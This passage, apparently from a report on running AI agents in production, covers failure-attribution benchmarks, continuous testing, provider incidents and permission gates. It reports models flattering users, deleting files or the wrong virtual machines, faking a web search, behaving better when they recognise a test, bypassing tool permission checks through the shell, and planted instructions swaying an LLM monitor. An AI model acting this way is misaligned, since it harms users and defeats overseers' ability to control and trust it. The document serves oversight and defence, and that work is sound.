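The full record nearly doubled the reviewer's accuracy in finding the faulty step. Suppose one agent tells another that an order will arrive on Friday, and the second passes this on to a customer. If the order arrives on Monday, a record of outputs shows only that both agents made the same false statement. The second agent's input would show whether it relied on the first agent's message or invented the date without seeing it. A company that records only outputs to save space is much less likely to find the faulty step.

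Naming the component is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer candidates. A reviewer can also name the right component but choose the wrong step within it. Without the correct answer to the task, accuracy on the full record fell to 59.1 per cent for the component and 26.1 per cent for the step. This is closer to the situation of a company that has received a complaint but doesn't know the correct answer.

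Early mistakes were the hardest to find in one of the research systems, Magentic-One. Reviewers placed 52 per cent of the decisive steps in the last third of its runs but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may do no visible damage until the system has tried and abandoned several approaches.

### Results from newer models

The strongest reviewers in TraceElephant's comparison of models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Newer models have overtaken all three. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on Who&When, whose short runs average nine steps and long runs 29.

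| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Even the best of these models missed the decisive step in about half of the short runs and three-fifths of the long ones. The ranking between them means little, because the percentages for long runs appear to come from a test set of only 28, so a single run changes a score by 3.6 points. Other evaluations also report low accuracy. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best method tested found the decisive step in 45.2 per cent of 126 short runs from Who&When, against 11.9 per cent for random guessing. *ReCast* (2026) reports between 16 and 32 per cent for GPT-5.6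 Luna, judging one step at a time, on parts of Who&When and TraceElephant.

A reviewer that picks a step close to the right one can still help an investigator who reads the surrounding steps. In *DeFA* (2026), one reviewer found the exact step in 27.2 per cent of runs and came within three steps in 60.9 per cent. *FALAT* (2026) reports that its method found the exact step in 22 to 29 per cent of the long runs and came within five steps in up to 53 per cent. But five steps either way covers 11 steps, more than a third of an average long run, so a good part of that improvement could be luck.

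Zheng and colleagues also found signs that small models' internal activity contains information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the step. On short runs, the probe for a small Qwen model was right 47.6 per cent of the time, while the model itself was right at most 14.3 per cent of the time when asked. Unlike the model, the probe was trained on labelled examples of the task, which may explain some of the gap.

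### Whether a failure has a single cause

All these scores rest on the assumption that there is one right answer. The experts who labelled TraceElephant first worked independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then settled the uncertain cases together. Even careful people with the full record sometimes pick different steps. Alpha is not the percentage of correct answers, so the 0.64 can't be compared directly with the AI reviewer's 30.3 per cent.

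*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement is often legitimate. For the study, three experts marked every faulty step in 289 runs, explained each choice and said what the agent should have done instead. They differed over the faulty step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, and so sees an error where they start writing code. Another accepts both approaches and places the error later.

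Three people reading the email record might do the same. A database engineer would blame the search by surname, a developer the draft that mixed up two customers, and a compliance officer the approval. A change at any of these steps could have prevented the disclosure. Chen and colleagues' rule selects one of these answers, which helps explain why their experts agreed fairly well. By contrast, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them as wrong, so that a developer can start with those that every expert marked.

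Earlier benchmarks made AI reviewers look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers covered many of the experts' different views and gave similar reasons. This is a fair criticism of marking every alternative answer wrong. However, a reviewer that may answer several times also has more chances to pick a step that somebody marked, and a company would have more suggestions to check.

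Disagreement over labels can't explain all the errors, either. In TraceElephant, removing the inputs and metadata cut accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3 to about 17 per cent, measured against the same labels. If the labels were mostly subjective, removing evidence should have made much less difference.

### Why planted errors are a poor guide

Real failures are scarce and expensive to label, so many researchers plant errors instead. They take a run, make an agent do something wrong at a chosen step and let it continue. They then know where the error is without asking an expert, and can produce thousands of examples. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has more than 12,000 labelled runs.

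Planting an error in an agent's run can leave marks unrelated to the error itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from the benchmark Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text game. The benchmark's makers had planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after that step. A rule that always chose the last step with any written reasoning therefore identified the correct step 99.7 per cent of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said.

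The wording also revealed the error. A simple classifier that counted words found the planted error in all 311 runs, although it read the reasoning at each step separately and so could not check one step against another. For example, when the agent declared that a book was ready to be placed, only an earlier step showed that it had not found the book. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, chose the right step in 58.8 per cent of cases. In a second system, with 3,276 runs, the classifier was right 95.2 per cent of the time.

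Xu and Gao then tested whether AI reviewers rely on these marks. They added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, where it had been missing. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for the task, lost at most nine percentage points. Models trained on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100 per cent but lost between 31 and 99 points. A company that chose its reviewer by the original scores would have bought one that worked only on runs with no reasoning after the error.

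On another benchmark, AFTraj, word counting and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3 per cent on 163 failures. Word counting found 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 and 54.5 per cent. With a few more natural failures in the test, GPT-4.1 would have scored higher. The type of task may account for some of the difference between the results on planted and natural errors, because every coding failure in the test was planted, while most failures in tasks that required tools were natural.

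Scoring rules can hide the same weakness. The Aegis benchmark tests the ability to identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent.

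Planted errors can also differ in kind from natural ones. Researchers choose which mistakes to plant and usually put one in each run, whereas a real failure may result from several small misjudgements, none of which would have caused it alone. *CatchBench* sets five tests that planted errors must pass before they count as evidence. For example, the errors must match a documented kind of failure and be hard to detect from traces of the planting. Zhao and colleagues applied the tests to their own two sets of planted errors and gave neither set any weight in their conclusions. One set failed because a simple check for broken links between steps found every error, and the other did not have enough evidence to pass.

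An operator can still use planted errors to see whether a monitor is working at all. If the monitor misses an obvious one, something is wrong. But the operator should not use a score of 99 per cent on planted errors as the detection rate for real errors in the base-rate calculation.

### Explaining why

To explain a failure, a reviewer has to identify the kind of fault and its source. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish faults in the model, the harness, the environment and the grading. They collected 50 failed runs with very long records (a median of 286,000 tokens) and had people label the type of the first serious error in each.

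Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It tended to find a plausible cause early and stop looking. When the researchers told it three more times to challenge its answer and search parts of the record it had not read, its score rose to 0.608. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, either kind of request raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so that model may have benefited simply from looking again.

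Further searching has limits. On TRAIL, another benchmark with long records, Opus 4.8 had read about 24,000 tokens by the end, while the median record had 100,000. Its accuracy in matching both the location and the type of error was 0.152, and GPT-5.5's was 0.207. On much shorter records there was little left to read, and repeated questioning often led reviewers to change right answers to wrong ones. An investigator should therefore ask for evidence from new parts of the record, and distrust a changed answer that comes without it.

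An explanation of a failure is more convincing if an experiment supports it. In TraceElephant, letting a reviewer change something at a suspected step and rerun the system from there to see whether the failure disappeared raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The email company could do the same with a test mail server, replacing the search for "Reed" with a search for Dana Reed's customer number and letting the agent write the draft again. If Daniel Reed's address disappeared, that would be evidence that the broad search led to the disclosure. But a model can write a different draft each time, so the company would need to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often the address appears.

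## Testing an agent continuously after deployment

Suppose the company replaces the search by surname with a search by customer number, and in repeated runs with the test mail server, Daniel Reed's address no longer appears in emails to Dana Reed. This result applies only to the agent as it was that day. To know whether the fault is still fixed six months later, the company has to repeat the experiment.

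Continuous testing means repeating tests for as long as the agent is in use, both on a schedule and after every change. In each test, someone chooses the agent's input and sets a standard for the right outcome in advance. Monitoring covers whatever inputs the agent receives in ordinary use. It can reveal a problem that nobody imagined, but only in situations that happen to occur, and often nobody knows what the agent should have done. With tests, the company can check every night how the agent handles a coincidence that occurs once a year. Testing before release uses many of the same methods, but on a system that users have not yet used.

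Nadella wants tests to cover the entire system, not only tasks that succeed. For the email agent, a tester could put an account number in a draft, then check that the gate blocks it, that the block appears in the record and that somebody responds to the alert.

### Why a pass expires

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools, data and users, and any of these can change after deployment. The company may add a line to the agent's instructions, or the supplier of the database tool may change the order of its search results. A second customer named Dana Reed may sign up. Staff who used the agent for late orders may start using it for refunds, which none of the tests cover.

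The model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, some companies that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got worse answers because of faults on Anthropic's servers, although the companies had changed nothing. Providers also put classifiers around their models to block or redirect certain requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 at any time, so any score can become outdated.

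*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt, OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of this variation. An operator can't see most such changes, so it needs to test on a schedule even when it has changed nothing itself.

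### Five methods

A regression set is a fixed collection of tasks with known correct outcomes. The company might keep 300 of them, including one that asks the agent to write to Dana Reed when the database also contains a Daniel Reed. Every night, and before any change goes live, a program restores a copy of the database to the same starting state and runs the agent on each task. It checks which records the agent opened and what the agent wrote in the email, and compares the results with those of the previous version. Whenever the company fixes a fault, it adds a task that would reveal the fault if it came back. The set cannot catch faults that nobody wrote a task for. Some tasks will also be wrong, as half of those in the airline benchmark were, so people have to read a sample of the records.

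In a staged release, the harness sends a small random share of real work to the new version and the rest to the old one. The company compares the rates of blocked drafts, corrections and complaints, and increases the share if the new version does no worse. This tests the new version with real requests, tools and users, but any faults can cause real harm. Rare faults also take a long time to appear. At 10 million runs a year, a 1 per cent share is 100,000 runs, so a fault that discloses private data once in 100,000 runs would take a year to appear on average.

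Some faults also need a trigger that may not occur during the rollout. Google's account of a 2025 cloud outage, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes a change that was released region by region. The faulty code never ran during the rollout because only a later policy change could trigger it.

Replay tests a new version of an agent on the action records of past runs. The company gives the new version a record up to a chosen point and checks what it does next. The test harness intercepts tool calls so that, for example, old emails aren't sent again. Replay can reveal changes in how the agent handles real requests, including odd ones that no tester would invent. It requires records with full inputs, which contain customers' data. It also becomes less reliable once the new version departs from the old run. For example, if the new version searches by customer number and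 the old one didn't, the record has no result for that search, and the test needs another source for it.

Testers can cause faults deliberately to see what the agent does when its surroundings fail. For example, they can make the database time out, or have the mail server accept an email but return an error, and check whether the agent sends the email again. Williams and colleagues remark that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of complaints about the company's coding agent, describes a problem that such a test could find. When the agent failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. If the agent is interrupted after the deletion, the user is left without the file. An ordinary test, which doesn't interrupt the agent, would miss this problem. Testers can only try the faults they think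 of, and there are too many combinations of faults to try them all.

In a simulated attack, the tester plays the adversary, for instance by hiding an instruction in a customer's message and checking whether the agent obeys it. A fixed list of attacks can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model got better at resisting instructions hidden in email tools and slightly worse at resisting those hidden in the results of function calls. But OpenAI drew both tests from data it had also used in training, and it acknowledges that they don't show how the model would handle new attacks. Its test of attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules is more demanding, because the simulated attacker adapts over several turns. Even then, the success rate in simulated attacks is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed in use, since real attackers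 choose their own methods and repeat what works.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 independent tests that resemble its real work. The calculation used earlier for 75 clean records also gives an upper limit for the agent's true failure rate, p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The limit holds at 95 per cent confidence. For any large number of clean tests, it is about 3 divided by the number of tests. If the agent takes a million actions a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 1,000. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need about three million clean tests. Running 300 tasks ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent tests, because an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again.

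A second calculation applies when the company wants to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version succeeds in 95 per cent of runs and the new one in 93 per cent. At 10 million runs a year, that would mean 200,000 more failures. The usual standard for a comparison is 5 per cent significance, so that it reports a difference one time in 20 when there is none, and 80 per cent power, so that it detects a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

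n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.93, this gives 7.84 × 0.1126 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 runs per version. Detecting a fall of one point instead of two takes nearly four times as many, about 8,100.

Smaller tests easily mislead. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, gave one model the same 150 maths problems ten times without changing anything. Its score ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 per cent, a difference of seven problems, and 22 per cent of the pairs of runs differed by at least three points. Someone who ran the set once before an update and once after could have mistaken this chance variation for an effect of the update. The experiment was small, was run by a software vendor and did not involve tools.

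Arnob avoided false alarms by comparing the runs problem by problem instead of by their totals. An operator can save work the same way. If 4 per cent of tasks pass on the old version and fail on the new one, and 2 per cent do the reverse, running about 1,200 tasks on both versions is enough to detect the two-point fall. If nothing has changed, daily comparisons at 5 per cent significance will still produce about 18 false alarms a year. The operator can repeat any comparison that shows a change before acting on it, or set a stricter threshold.

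### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Providers have far more tests and users than the email company, but their tests have still missed faults that users noticed. For example, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

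OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing the model: automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the figures and released it.

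More trial users would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could improve the score. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the sycophancy worse. It had tested the update's changes one at a time, and each looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that they caused the problem in combination.

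Early use and feedback led OpenAI to change the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

### Three server faults in August 2025

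The next case took much longer to resolve. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine change to how the system distributed traffic increased the share on 29 August, and it reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could remove the most probable next word from the model's options.

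Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Few requests were affected, which also made detection harder. Even if all of the 0.8 per cent of requests affected at first had failed, an agent's success rate would have dropped only from 95 per cent to about 94.2 per cent. By the formula above, detecting that drop would take some 14,000 runs per version. The faults were also intermittent, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

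Users' reports were the better signal, but they described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most affected conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished the last rollouts on 18 September. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the faults.

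Anthropic has since written more sensitive tests and committed to running them continuously on the servers that customers use. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would have passed throughout. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who thought the response relied too heavily on such evaluations and noted the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. His criticism is fair for the fault in choosing the next word, because a unit test would have checked that calculation whether or not Claude could recover from the mistake.

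### Claude Code in spring 2026

Testing the model on its real servers would not have exposed the next set of faults, because they were in the harness. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that reduced the quality of its work. Anyone who called the model directly, without Claude Code or the related products, got the same quality as before. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, gives these details:

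| Change | In effect | Result | What happened in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted | The bug needed an idle session, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
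| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Several weeks of tests showed no loss |

In the first case, the tests worked but the judgement was wrong. The bug in the second case got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the complete product and everyday use by Anthropic's staff, many of whom were using a different build from the public one. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it on the public build might have caught the bug, but someone would have had to think of it. For the third change, Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

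Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Some users produced evidence from action records that Anthropic's tests had not. Stella Laurenzo, for example, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,000 tool calls, according to the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026).

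Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has promised to have more staff use the public build and to gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, so that there is time to observe them.

### A verbal habit and deleted files

A milder fault of 2026, the habit OpenAI's models had developed of mentioning goblins and other creatures, lasted longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company began investigating after complaints, following the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI explains that no falling test score pointed to the cause and that a single goblin in an answer looked harmless. The habit came from a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports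 that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblins, and that OpenAI withdrew it in March. A separate count for each personality would have shown the problem, which an average over all responses would have largely hidden.

In another case, tests did find the weakness, but some users still had no protection from it. Before users complained in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, OpenAI had found it slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. In one internal case, the agent could not find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it deleted three others. OpenAI recommended supervising long jobs. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that the later deletions happened mostly when users had given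 the agent full access without a sandbox.

These accounts can't show how often testing works, because providers rarely publish post-mortems of faults they catch before release. They do suggest that providers should treat complaints as evidence early on, although people in Daniel Reed's position rarely know they have anything to complain about.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, so even a large and varied set of tests could make it look safer than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which look for deception and similar misconduct. Test awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that its rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an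 early and a late version of one OpenAI model.

Anthropic has tried suppressing awareness of being tested inside Claude Opus 4.6. The results suggested that the model might cooperate with harmful requests more readily in realistic conditions than in ordinary tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* also discusses the possibility that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises attempted misuse. If so, suppressing the suspicion would also weaken a defence that works in real use. The method mainly reduced what the model wrote about being tested and may have left unwritten awareness largely intact.

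One reply is to build tests from real use, so that there is less to recognise. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from which they had removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. Another model then searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known ones. To see whether a model could tell the difference, they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests:

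| Source | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Six conventional sets of tests | 98.9% to 100% |

Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the conventional tests recognisable. These results measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted. But the model's own reasoning followed a similar pattern. It covered how someone would check or grade the work in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, 0.08 per cent of replayed ones, and 62 to 76 per cent of the alignment tests.

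The replays also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. Where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. They would have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. But for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of this fault per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because little did change.

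Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure which occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million replays. It has about a one in ten chance of appearing. Conventional tests of extreme situations are therefore still necessary, even if models recognise that they are being tested.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because the replay must also supply the responses of their tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by the company's staff, researchers had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model that had to pick the real run from a pair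 chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. A more capable model might spot differences that this judge missed.

The main study excluded business accounts and companies that use the model through OpenAI's API, so its forecasts may not apply to the email agent. The company can instead replay its own records with the agent's tools disconnected from the outside world. Those records contain real names, untidy requests and half-finished orders, which make the test harder to detect than invented data such as a customer called "Test User".

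### The EU's duty to keep watching

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up and document a "post-market monitoring system" in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

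Like the logging rules, this duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the postponed rules apply. The email agent would probably fall outside it. Article 72 does not require any of the five methods, and it sets no frequency or sample size. A provider could plan to run 150 tasks every quarter and compare the totals, but this comparison would miss a fall in success from 95 to 93 per cent about nine times in ten.

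## Who controls an agent's permissions and shutdown

Testing can show the email company that its agent sometimes tries to send an account number, but the company needs control over the agent to stop further attempts. Under independent management, the operator, not the model or its provider, decides what an agent may access, what it may do and when it stops. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". For example, a company can rent a model and still control access to its own database.

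### Four places to put a limit

Suppose the company wants to keep account numbers out of outgoing email. It could rely on any of these:

| Who applies the limit | What it looks like | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A line in the prompt: "Never email account numbers" | The model overlooks it, or a planted instruction overrides it |
| The harness | A check that runs before the email tool does | The agent reaches the mail server some other way |
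| The provider | A filter on the provider's servers | The provider changes it, or it does not cover this company's rules |
| The operator | A rule on the company's own mail server | The company sets it up wrongly |

The harness can belong to the operator, the provider or a third company, so a limit in the harness is only as independent as the harness's owner. Many companies rent the model, the harness and the tools from one provider, which runs them all on its own servers. The customer sets permissions in the provider's console, but the provider's software applies them, and the provider chooses which settings exist and what their defaults are. When Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code, it changed who reviews actions for everyone who keeps the default settings.

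Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a hosted control works. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source agent frameworks but left out hosted platforms because they offer no local software to instrument.

The company can check who controls the agent by imagining that it is sending bad emails on a Sunday night and nobody at the provider answers. If the agent uses a mailbox and a database login that the company issued, the company can stop the emails by disabling both, whatever the provider's servers are doing. If the provider also hosts the mailbox and the customer data, the company depends on the provider's stop button and support desk.

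### The reference monitor

Nadella bases his demand for controls outside the model on a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Security engineers call the enforcing component a reference monitor. It checks each attempt to use a file, network connection or other resource, and allows or refuses it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to work by Anderson in 1972. A reference monitor must always be invoked, be protected from tampering, and be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

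Agents can often bypass permission checks. Li and colleagues found that coding agents put access checks inside individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell, the tool for running commands. Similarly, a check on the email tool doesn't stop an agent from running a command that contacts the mail server directly. The company can prevent this by having the mail server accept messages only from the gate that checks the agent's actions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead puts the gate beneath the tools, where it intercepts the requests that a running tool's programs make to the operating system and the network. Even a script that the agent has just written has to pass the gate. A refused request fails with a permission error, and the agent receives a note explaining why.

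A gate is not protected from tampering if its settings are in a file that the agent can edit. Gates that use a language model to judge actions may also be vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that one such monitor received text that the agent controlled, so an instruction planted in that text could influence the monitor's judgment.

A short rule is easy to verify. For example, "The recipient's address must match the customer number in the request" takes a few lines of code. The core of *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, has machine-checked proofs, but they cover only whether the monitor follows its rules. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and if someone has corrupted the customer directory, it will follow the rule and still approve the wrong address.

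The criteria conflict in the case of the email to Dana Reed. Deciding whether a draft discloses someone else's private information may take a language model or a person, and nobody can verify either line by line. The company can use a small monitor for whatever a rule can express and add a model or a manager for the rest, as long as it does not expect the model or manager to be as reliable as the monitor. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in the prompt meet none of the three criteria. These rules are still worth writing because they may reduce bad attempts, but the company should plan for the model to break them.

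### Identity, least privilege and an inventory

An agent should have its own account so that a monitor can identify which requests come from it. If the email agent logs in as J. Marsh, the mail server cannot distinguish the agent's messages from Marsh's, and the company cannot cut off the agent without also locking Marsh out. In Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a design for controlling tool calls, each agent has a cryptographic identity that accompanies every call and a trust score that falls when the agent breaks a rule.

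Knowing an agent's identity does not settle whether it may take a particular action. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) writes that agents have "passwords but no permission slips". The distinction is sound, although Uchibeke works for a company that sells permission controls for agents. The email agent's login proves that the request to send draft 2 comes from that agent, but not that the agent may send Daniel Reed's address to Dana Reed.

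Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. To write about a late order, the agent needs one customer's name, email address and order status. If its database account had been unable to read account numbers, draft 1 could not have contained one. If each request had been limited to a single customer number, Daniel Reed's address would never have reached the prompt, and the disclosure could not have happened whatever the model did. These limits would be less convenient for Marsh, who typed a name and would now have to look up a number or choose between two Reeds.

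Li and colleagues found that when an agent starts sub-agents to do part of its work, they inherit its permissions. A sub-agent that only searches the database should not be able to send email. Many harnesses also do little to isolate agents. In the survey *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), 17 per cent of the projects ran agents directly on the host computer with no isolation, and another 45 per cent only put them in a separate process.

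The company needs an inventory of its agents. It would list each agent's owner, purpose, model and harness versions, tools, every account and access token, and the person who can stop it. When Marsh leaves, the company can then find the agents Marsh set up and reassign or remove them. Tracking the tokens matters as much as tracking the agents, because a forgotten token works for anyone who finds it, including an agent that shouldn't have it.

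### What a permission gate can catch

A gate that checks only which tool an agent has called must allow all emails or none. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run, and shuts the program down if the number is zero. The design's gate therefore checks the agent, the user, the tool and the arguments together. The paper also recommends a "propose" version of every tool that acts, so that most changes pass through a system that keeps a history and can reverse them.

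Aegis, the gate whose records Nian and colleagues graded against their five conditions, checks tool calls in three stages, according to Yuan, Su and Zhao's *AEGIS* (2026). It first extracts all the text in a call's arguments, including text nested several layers deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns of known dangers, such as a command that would smuggle instructions into a database, and finally applies the operator's own rules. After these checks, Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. During a hold the agent does nothing else, and the software checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes, a limit that P. Lin's three minutes and 22 seconds would have met.

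Nian and colleagues cite the test results as evidence that such gates are practical. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in a hundred was delayed by 23.1 milliseconds or more.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the gate will stop real attacks. Even if the 48 test attacks were a random sample of those it will face, the calculation used earlier for clean tests shows that it could still miss about 6 per cent of the attacks it faces. The sample was not random, because the researchers drew it from documented techniques. The gate's 22 patterns also target well-known techniques, so the test mostly confirms that they match the kinds of attack their designers had in mind. A real attacker can study the patterns, which are public, and devise attacks that they do not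 match. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is not exhaustive and that the gate may miss new variants. The gate also offers no protection against calls that bypass its software. Nian and colleagues, some of whom built Aegis, say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

At a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent per tool call, 10 million runs a year like the email run, with three calls each, would produce 360,000 false alarms, or almost 1,000 a day. That many would soon cause approval fatigue. But all six false alarms in the test came from ordinary database queries with an "or" between two conditions, which resemble a known attack. An operator could make an exception for that tool, and an operator whose agents never write such queries might see hardly any false alarms.

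Neither figure shows whether a gate would have protected Daniel Reed. Pattern matching can detect an account number, but a postal address is normal in an email about a late order if it belongs to the right customer. To catch the mistake, the gate would have to compare every address in the draft with the recipient's customer record, and the company would have to think of that rule before the complaint arrived.

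### Why blocking does not replace audit

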